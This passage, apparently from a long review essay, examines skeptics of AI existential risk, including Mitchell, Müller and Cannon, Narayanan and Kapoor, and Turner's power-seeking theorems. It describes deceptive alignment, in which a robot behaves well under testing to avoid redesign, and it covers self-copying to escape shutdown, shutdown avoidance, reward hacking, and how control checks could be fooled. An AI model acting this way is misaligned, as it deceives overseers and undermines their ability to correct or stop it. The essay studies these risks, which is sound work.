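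Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would probably hide its motives from the people selecting it, but they object that explaining selfishness by deception assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This objection works against Hendrycks, who needs selection to account for selfishness, but not against instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave outside the scope of their paper. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee, and not about itself, still has a reason to appear docile if its developers would otherwise replace it with a robot that makes tea.

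Boudry concedes that AI would be dangerous under either of two conditions, both involving blind selection. One is a deliberate tournament like the "Robotic Park" imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a fenced-off factory where millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Boudry says Pinker concedes this too. The other, which Boudry considers the more likely accident, is that AI systems "go feral", as escaped domestic animals do, and begin to copy themselves and compete without human supervision. After enough rounds of selection, he expects the survivors to resist being switched off, and he thinks people should probably ban self-replicating AI.

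The paper adds that escaped systems intelligent enough to plan their own development might not evolve blindly. Neither condition covers how an escape would begin. A careless developer could release a program that copies itself, as people already do with computer viruses. But an agent with a long task and internet access could also have a reason to copy itself somewhere its owner couldn't switch it off, so Boudry's feral scenario could start with the instrumental reasoning he rejects.

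## Mitchell and others who deny that intelligence and goals come apart

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks no machine could become generally intelligent without also acquiring common sense and values, which would keep it from doing anything as foolish as turning the planet into paperclips. She rejects the view, shared by LeCun, Zador and Pinker, that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal. They find that view reassuring because it leaves engineers free to choose the goal.

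### The climate machine

Russell asked in The New York Times what would happen if people told a superintelligent climate system to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019) answered him in the same newspaper with *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She found it implausible that a machine could outdo people in every field, including social skills, and keep the speed and precision of a computer, yet lack the common sense to see that people don't want to be killed to lower carbon dioxide.

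Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest of it. She expects the same of a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society, rather than simply being "inserted" by engineers, and its social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She suspects, though she admits she can't prove it, that supposed defects such as emotion and irrational bias are part of what makes people generally intelligent.

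Mitchell supports her view with a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He thought it might not, because human neurons perform elaborate calculations but nobody can load a grocery bill into them. This is a good reason not to assume that a thinking machine would keep every advantage of a calculator. But such a machine could still use a calculator, as people do, and the example has no bearing on what goals the machine would have.

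In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell explicitly rejected Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. She drew on research into embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control sensing and movement, and psychologists and linguists have found that many abstract concepts are based on physical ones. Mitchell concluded that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's objectives.

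This directly challenges the version of orthogonality that the risk argument needs, which is that getting smarter does not by itself improve a system's goals. Mitchell thinks a machine would pick up values from the same social life that taught it common sense, but her evidence comes almost entirely from humans. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom grants that an intelligent social species might care about loyalty, free-riders and reputation, but says that an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake. Mitchell would answer that a machine can't understand people without something like a social life of its own.

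Even if she is right about that, it matters which desires come with intelligence. Tyrants grow up in human society, and many have excellent social judgment.

### Knowing what people want

In June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at a Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Von Wendt (2023) summarizes the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and admits to being heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark. According to this summary, Mitchell thinks a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really want. A reader commented that her opponents had missed a chance to reply that the AI would understand people's goals but not care about them.

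Pinker's point about intentions has the same problem. A con artist has to know what his victims want, and he can steal more when he understands them better.

Mitchell's best answer is that the con artist can read people because he is human himself. On her account, knowing what matters to people depends on having emotions, a body and a social life. A machine with none of these would keep misreading people and would be too inept to take over the world. If it had all of them, it would also have picked up human values. If she is right, no machine could be both capable enough to be dangerous and indifferent enough to harm people.

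The con artist is a problem for the second half of this answer, because he has human emotions and steals anyway. Language models are a problem for the first half. Mitchell told The Hub before the debate that current systems "have no desires" and can't know the world as people do, because they learn passively from text. But they interpret everyday requests well enough for people to rely on them. If they do this without desires, as she says, then much useful understanding is possible without values. She could reply that such systems still lack general intelligence. But then her view is reassuring only if a machine needs humanlike understanding before it can do serious harm, and she hasn't shown that it does.

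### The cup of coffee

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), Mitchell responded to AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's version of the instrumental convergence argument, which treats survival as a subgoal. She called it a very old argument, restated it accurately, and then said that people don't behave as it describes. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee, she said, doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid being stopped.

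She is challenging Goal Pursuit, as Thorstad did with his bank robbery example. Her example is weaker than his because gathering the world's resources would hardly help with the errand. If you have a 98% chance of bringing back the coffee without preparing, perfect preparation could add only 2% of the value of one cup, and the coffee would arrive too late for your friend if you took over the world first. Even an agent that cared only about coffee would go and get it without further preparation, unless extra safety took almost no time or effort, as in Russell's toy model.

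People do pursue instrumental goals when they take on a larger job. For example, a café owner might want her café to stay open for ten years and value that outcome at 100. Insurance would raise the chance of it from 80% to 85%, a gain of 5, and would cost her 2, so she buys it. Sabotaging the café across the street would raise the chance by 10 percentage points, a gain of 10, but she counts the harm to her neighbor as a loss of 30, so she doesn't do it. A manager who cared only about the café's survival would do both.

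Mitchell is wrong that people don't act on instrumental subgoals, but right that most people stop well before causing a catastrophe. Her example refutes the claim that any intelligent agent will pursue useful means without limit. It doesn't show that a machine would have the competing goals that restrain a person. For that, she needs her 2019 claim that general intelligence brings values with it, which she says she can't prove.

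Another comparison she makes in the same conversation makes this claim harder to defend. Borrowing from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, she says that people model their AI fantasies on big corporations, which pursue shareholder value even if it destroys the world. But a corporation is made up of people, who have emotions, bodies and plenty of common sense. If a corporation can still pursue a single goal at everyone else's expense, then a highly capable system can contain plenty of common sense without having sensible goals.

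Mitchell also points out that nobody expects Sora, which generates videos, to protect itself from shutdown so it can finish a video. The example has the same limitation as Boudry's chess engine, because Sora doesn't choose among actions that could affect whether it keeps running.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) question whether the two premises of the risk argument fit together. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises on a charitable reading, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each.

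In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities raised to a much higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid even if both premises are true.

Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because a general intelligence can reflect on its goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide this is pointless and stop. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it's unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but it only evaluates positions and moves on the board.

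To become a threat, such a program would have to look beyond the game and notice, for example, that people could switch it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to change frames as part of general intelligence. An adult who plays chess with a child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the risk argument allows an advanced Go program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

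In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A program that finds means to a goal can reason about more than the Go board. Once it understands the wider world, it has the same reason to stay switched on as Omohundro's chess robot.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that people can, including the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. But it measures utility only in games won, and by that measure killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero. It would therefore reject the thought as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

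Reflecting on its goal wouldn't normally lead the machine to change it either. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal can judge only by the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal, just as Omohundro's robot has a reason not to start caring about checkers. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the ecosystem goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because this will leave more paperclips than refusing would.

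One of Müller and Cannon's examples supports Häggström. They compare a foot soldier, who carries out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general considers far more than the soldier, but she never asks whether she wants to win the war. Her wider view helps her find better means to a fixed end, so there is a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

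Häggström answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but he assumes that the machine has one stable final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his defense circular. He attributes people's frequent changes in what they want to confusion about their own goals, and a machine trained on human writing and rewarded for many different things might be just as confused. Before Häggström replied, Cannon had asked readers of the forum LessWrong for criticism in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. In that thread, those defending the paper argued that anyone who relies on instrumental intelligence should explain what it would look like in the machines people are building. This is a reasonable demand, and the standard theory of rational choice doesn't meet it.

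But a machine that can revise its goals can also make them worse. One reader in the thread imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each may find flaws in his own arguments, but he need not change sides, because he supports his country for historical reasons rather than logical ones.

### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

Häggström thinks reflection would make machines good only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out.

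The case against the thesis in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* depends on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Its author gives this view about an 85% chance of being true. If Häggström's other two conditions were equally likely and all three were independent, the chance of all three holding would be 0.85³, or about 61%. Many philosophers would put it much lower, since all three conditions are controversial.

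The third is the hardest to establish. A moral realist in the LessWrong thread granted that a paperclip maximizer could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked why this knowledge would change its behavior. Müller and Cannon reply that several traditions in ethics, including Kant's, hold that someone who really knows what is right has a motive to do it. They say that anyone who thinks a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation must argue for it, and that this argument would make orthogonality unnecessary. They are right about the burden of proof, but replacing orthogonality with such an argument would do little damage to the case for AI risk, which requires only a machine whose knowledge doesn't correct its goals.

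Even a machine that always acted on objective morality might be dangerous. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of this possibility, in which maximizing pleasure is the right thing to do and a machine might therefore have a moral reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Someone who sets this possibility aside might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. A 61% chance that it is true would then cut the overall risk to about 4%.

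Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between these extremes. Reflection might lead each machine toward one of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where it starts. This is compatible with Mitchell's idea that goals develop as a mind does, but it doesn't assume that they develop well. Designers would then have to start a machine where reflection leads to a good goal. Müller and Cannon say they could be wrong, and that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

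### Does a dangerous machine have to care?

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, gives a different reason to doubt that survival could be a subgoal. He works on the enactive approach, which holds that thinking grows out of the way living things keep themselves going. A cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The membrane has to let nutrients in while holding the cell together, so the cell must keep adjusting to changes around it. Things are good or bad for the cell because it can fail and die.

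Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that to care about surviving, an AI would need a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would keep working. The body wouldn't have to look human. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow, because it would put its own existence ahead of its owner's goals. Language models aren't like this, since producing the wrong words doesn't damage them. The essay concludes that, on this view, Hinton's argument fails because self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal.

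This conclusion may well be right if having a goal means caring about it in Di Paolo's sense. But Bostrom had already allowed for an artificial agent that places no value on its own survival, and his argument is about what that agent would do. The gridworld agent that learned to press a button to prevent its interruption had no body and nothing to lose in Di Paolo's sense. It pressed the button because training had reinforced actions that led to higher scores. The risk argument requires only this kind of behavior in a system that can foresee a threat to its plan and act to prevent it.

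Mitchell accepts something close to this. She told Quanta that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". A system could cause harm through role-play without caring about anything, though this differs from planning to avoid shutdown.

The enactive view would be a stronger objection if a system had to care about something to be competent. Perhaps only a creature with something at stake can work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. Müller and Cannon emphasize this ability to change frames. A machine without it would need people to keep telling it what matters, and could never carry out a long plan against their wishes. Researchers can test whether machines have this limit by giving them longer and less predictable tasks. The Quanta essay itself describes AI agents that carry out multistep plans without the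 kind of self-maintenance Di Paolo has in mind.

Di Paolo's robot would also be harder to control than the machines Bostrom worries about, because it would value its survival as an end in itself. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. LeCun's proposed machine, with its built-in hunger and pain, would be a small step toward such a robot.

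### Skeptics who contradict one another

LeCun, Pinker and Boudry argue that a clever machine need not want power, because intelligence is separate from goals. Mitchell denies that the two are separate, and Müller and Cannon deny it for general intelligence. LeCun told The Hub that engineers will build machines "to be subservient to us", which assumes that engineers can choose a machine's goals, and Mitchell doubts this. Pinker is on both sides, since he separates thinking from wanting but also calls a machine with a single-minded goal "artificially stupid".

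LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments conflict, so combining them doesn't make a stronger case against worrying about AI risk. LeCun relies on engineers to choose a system's goal, which he can't count on if Mitchell is right that goals depend on intelligence. If LeCun is right instead, Mitchell can't count on intelligence to correct a badly chosen goal.

LeCun could be right that intelligence doesn't make goals good, and Mitchell could also be right that engineers can't simply insert the goals they want. In that case, a machine could pick up bad goals from its training and surroundings and keep them however intelligent it became. A skeptic therefore can't assume that people are safe because either engineers will choose good goals or intelligence will bring them.

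## Skeptics who say such systems will not be built or put in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI even if some systems have bad goals that greater intelligence does not correct. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that organizations hand over important decisions slowly and can tightly limit what a system can do. If they are right, both theses could be true and the risk conclusion still false, because no dangerous system would get the power it had a reason to seek.

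### Earning trust with small jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the risk argument through the paperclip maximizer, which, as they describe it, takes its goal literally and realizes that power and resources would help. That is a fair summary of instrumental convergence, and they don't dispute it. They object that nobody would put such a machine in a position to act on that reasoning, because a system would have to perform reliably in less important work long before an organization let it make consequential decisions.

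Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They call this response "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", so it doesn't depend on luck or unusual foresight.

This filter could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is over-literal and each small job has a 30% chance of exposing the fault. Only about 3% of the over-literal systems would get through ten jobs, and they would make up about 0.3% of the systems that went on to important work. The owners would only have to notice bad behavior, without knowing its cause.

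The history of self-driving cars supports the argument. Development took more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could scale up each round of testing. Waymo, the cautious company, now leads the field, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures. Some people who worry about AI risk accept part of the argument. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* concedes that "significant cracks" have appeared in the ideas behind the paperclip story.

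But two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples show how the filter can fail. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital wouldn't know when it needed the prediction. The tool passed its tests without any intention to deceive. The second example is social media, where companies gave recommendation algorithms enormous influence and regulators were slow to act, partly because social harms are so hard to trace to an algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. The filter should work much better for uses that resemble transportation.

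They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for one essay, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about who would put a dangerous system in charge, since armies at war may have strong reasons to do so without first trying the system on small jobs.

### Passing the tests on purpose

The usual reply is that a capable system could behave well while people were testing it and differently once they trusted it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The coffee robot that acts docile to avoid being replaced is an example. Suppose the robot sent to the store cares only about paperclips and could gain 10 extra by stealing on its first errand. If it expects its owners to redesign it for stealing, it also expects to lose the 10,000 paperclips it could otherwise make later, so it pays at the till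 and obeys the speed limit. The threat of redesign therefore removes literal-minded robots but gives a farsighted robot a reason to behave until the threat no longer works.

In the earlier example, suppose the one bad system in ten is now farsighted, and each job has only a 1% chance of exposing it. About 90% of such systems would get through ten jobs, so the filter would barely reduce their share, from 10% at the start to 9% of the systems that reached important work.

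Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection themselves and acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They disagree with people who see deceptive alignment as a ticking time bomb because a superintelligent system would easily defeat any attempt to detect it. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers already test for it and advances in AI improve detection as well as deception. They add that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and rely on several layers of protection, many of them outside the system.

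This could work. If an inspection of the system's internals caught 80% of the deceivers, their share of the systems in important work would fall from 9% to about 2%. A second, equally good and independent check would reduce it to 0.4%. The second check would help less if systems that fool the first are more likely than other deceivers to fool the second, which may well be the case if they are good at recognizing tests.

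The answer addresses the right objection, but it loses much of the original argument's appeal, which was that ordinary business caution would be enough to filter out literal-minded robots. Filtering out deceptive ones requires methods that can distinguish real good behavior from a performance, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the usefulness of looking inside a system depends on its design and on how much people invest in the research. Calling this an engineering problem doesn't show that engineers will solve it before organizations start to trust the systems.

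They also doubt that the most worrying kind of agent, one trained by trial and error to maximize a single objective over a long period, would be very effective. They agree that such training is a notorious source of misalignment. One agent trained this way on a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expect agents like this to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. The boat-racing agent was quite effective at scoring points, though, and the convergence argument concerns what a better planner would do for the same kind of reward.

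### Keeping power out of reach

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a two-step path to catastrophe, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They say people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step and therefore try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful, and their broader case doesn't depend on spotting every bad system.

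They borrow most of their methods from other kinds of engineering. The cybersecurity principle of "least privilege" gives each user or program access only to what its task requires. Under this principle, the coffee robot may still have a reason to build a barrier around its off switch, but it can't get the materials. Circuit breakers stop a process automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make important actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also oversee more capable ones.

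This is the most practical form of LeCun's reply about safeguards, and people can accept it without agreeing about what the robot wants. But it works only if people keep the limits in place when loosening them would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that letting AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation". They expect market pressure to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That is plausible for error-prone systems, but a deceptive system would do its ordinary work well, so customers would have no reason to avoid it.

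The limits must also hold when a clever system tries to persuade people to loosen them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people using simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both is already close to the best possible, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. But a system seeking more access might not have to persuade anyone to act against their interests, since it could convince its operator, perhaps correctly, that the access would save money.

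### Replies to critics

The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two of them were that control without alignment is enough and that society can treat catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk and give it low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the matter. They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports their call for more research before drastic measures, but it gives much less support to assigning the risk a low priority, since astronomers resolved the question by treating the asteroid as worth tracking.

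Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, also argued that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting to its peak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that he had missed their premise. They count people's tools as part of human ability, so better AI also makes people better forecasters. This is a fair defense of the prediction about forecasting, but it doesn't show that people with AI tools could control a system that was working against them, since they would have to trust the tools.

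They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. On safety, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. They were more confident here than in the original essay, but the guide adds nothing to their earlier answer on deception. They also wrote that a reader can accept their views on the economy and reject their views on safety, because the arguments hardly overlap.

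One critic accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal but argued that its unexpected new abilities justified extraordinary government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They set out the drawbacks of such restrictions, proposed building resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and discussed why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because governments have put off building many of the defenses the two rely on against a misaligned system.

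Kapoor and Narayanan's longest reply on safety is *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026 after AI agents had broken into outside systems. They offer it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment. The incidents also challenge a central claim of their 2025 guide, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not when they develop it. The agents were still being evaluated and nobody had yet given them important work, and a filter on deployment can't stop a system that gains access during the tests.

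### Science fiction and fairy tales

In an October 2026 interview with the newspaper Libération, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd idea (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He summarizes Hinton's case for it as the claims that people have worked out how the brain functions, can reproduce it in silicon, and can make many copies and combine what the copies learn. Jordan says none of these steps is credible, but he doesn't explain why. At least the copying seems credible, since companies already run many copies of the same model.

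All of those steps concern how a machine might become extremely capable. Jordan doesn't address Hinton's argument about survival as a subgoal, which Mitchell answered. He blames that summer's hacking on bad engineering and says OpenAI let its agents do whatever they wanted. He mocks people who conclude that the agents are self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humanity. Russell's coffee robot needs neither self-awareness nor hostility, so Jordan is answering an argument that is much easier to rebut.

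The computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He rejects the idea that AI will design its own successors, calling it a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The age of an idea is a poor reason to reject it, and he gives no technical reason.

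Newport doesn't address either thesis, because he never asks what a very capable machine would want or why it might resist control. If he is right about capability, he doesn't need to, because the machines that the risk argument is about won't exist. But his phrase "many, many key technical innovations away" doesn't specify a date. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires powerful planning agents by 2070, and a field can produce many innovations in 44 years. Those agents also don't have to be the digital gods that Newport ridicules.

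Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, does contradict the orthogonality thesis directly, though he doesn't name it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he writes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Mitchell supports a similar claim with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, whereas Franzen presents his mainly as a belief.

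Jordan and Newport both blame the hacking on recklessness, which also creates a problem for the deployment argument. Newport compares it to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing, and says the leading labs seem incapable of reform. If he is right, some of the organizations with the most capable systems are not as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Cruise and Uber were reckless too, and that customers and regulators held them to account. But that took several years, and the cars did nothing to avoid being recalled, unlike the AI systems in the instrumental convergence argument.

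### What 2026 did to the premises

LeCun's 2019 remark about the sex of angels is outdated, since even Newport writes that millions of software developers use AI agents every day.

The economic premise has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that US growth was average and unemployment below 5%, and that radiologists, once thought vulnerable to automation, were still gaining jobs and higher wages. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI can't yet perform any job from 2022 from start to finish. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economic change takes decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. More important for the safety argument, an agent needs only access to do harm, and a company can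 grant that access long before it has reorganized around AI.

Newport's claim about the limits of language models looks weaker than it would have a year or two earlier. One of his readers pointed out that early in 2026 the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had solved it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that benchmarks are a poor guide to how useful models are in real work, which is often true. But such rapid progress makes it risky to base a case for safety on what the models can't do.

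Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid that mistake, since they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The exception is AI that improves itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it, and *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay based on two case studies. They argue that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems' technical design. But they concede in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

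## Philosophers who test instrumental convergence with decision theory

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much power people would let a machine have. Several philosophers ask the prior question of whether a capable agent with unknown goals would try to gain power at all. They translate Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence into decision theory (the mathematical study of rational choice) and check whether his conclusion follows. Much of this work responds to a set of theorems that seemed to prove Bostrom right.

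### Why keeping options open tends to pay

Alexander Turner, who reviewed the Facebook exchange under the username TurnTrout, also tried to resolve the dispute mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite LeCun and Zador, Pinker, and Mitchell for the view that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines as if they were human. They prove that the structure of the choices an agent faces can produce a tendency to seek power without a humanlike motive.

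They work with Markov decision processes, like Russell in the coffee example, but they leave the reward open. Power, for them, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent in state *s* has

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and *V*\* is the total reward the agent would collect from there if it followed the best possible plan. The discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can no longer influence that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

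A robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently into making coffee, tea or cocoa. Nobody knows what it wants, so each of the four lasting states gets a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. If the robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, shutdown is its best choice with probability 1/4, because each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

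These numbers depend on how someone draws the rewards. If only shutdown earned a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore want a result that holds for "most" reward functions, and they define "most" by shuffling rewards among states. For example, the rewards 10, 4, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

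The reason is a symmetry. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and coffee makes staying on best. Each assignment that favors shutdown therefore has its own partner that favors staying on, so assignments favoring shutdown can't outnumber those favoring staying on. Assignments that rank tea or cocoa first add to the number that favor staying on. The argument works for any four rewards because the options available after staying on include a relabeled copy of the single option available after shutdown.

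Thorstad restates the general results as two theorems. First, if the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabeled copy of those open to it in another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, entering the region with more options tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favor that action as favor the other.

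This answers the objection that shutdown avoidance requires a survival instinct. But the theorems describe agents that always find the best plan, and Turner and colleagues leave learning systems to future work. Rainbow, the gridworld algorithm that ignored its interruptions, shows why this limit matters. Turner later came to doubt how much his theorems reveal about real AI.

### Counting sheep in Dreamland

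Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a region he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do outside.

If six dream states replace the robot's shutdown state, there are nine lasting states, and the best one lies in Dreamland with probability 2/3. Dreamland also has more power than staying on to make drinks, at 6/7 against 3/4. With 1,000 dream states, the probability that the robot prefers to dream rises to 99.7%. The theorem that seemed to predict resistance to shutdown now predicts that most robots will choose to dream rather than stay on.

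Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers can remove the danger by telling agents about it, which Thorstad calls a failure of "threat durability". Alternatively, defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but it means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

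The robot example shows how much the probabilities depend on how the options are counted. If the six dream states always share one reward, Dreamland is best with probability 1/4, the same as shutdown. But if the robot is also indifferent between making coffee, tea and cocoa, only two distinct options remain, and each is best with probability 1/2. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the agent, because the symmetry argument doesn't settle that.

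A defender of instrumental convergence can plausibly say that the futures open to a working machine differ more than ways of counting sheep do. But that is a claim about what machines are likely to care about, so it needs separate evidence.

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing. Dreamland is a good objection to counting states, but it is a poor plan for controlling a machine because it is safe only if nobody can end the dream, which the model simply assumes. In a real data center, somebody could turn off the power, so a machine that valued its sheep would have the same reason to interfere as the coffee robot.

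### From shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad also accuses the theorems' defenders of "premise shifting". The risk argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems concern shutdown. Resistance to shutdown doesn't explain why a machine would try to take over, and Thorstad thinks it matters mainly later in the argument, as a reply to people who say they could simply turn such a machine off.

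Turner and colleagues, as Thorstad quotes them, conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that an agent that values its options need not want to get rid of humans, since a world without people might offer fewer options. Gaining power in Turner and colleagues' technical sense need not harm humans either. An agent gains such power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

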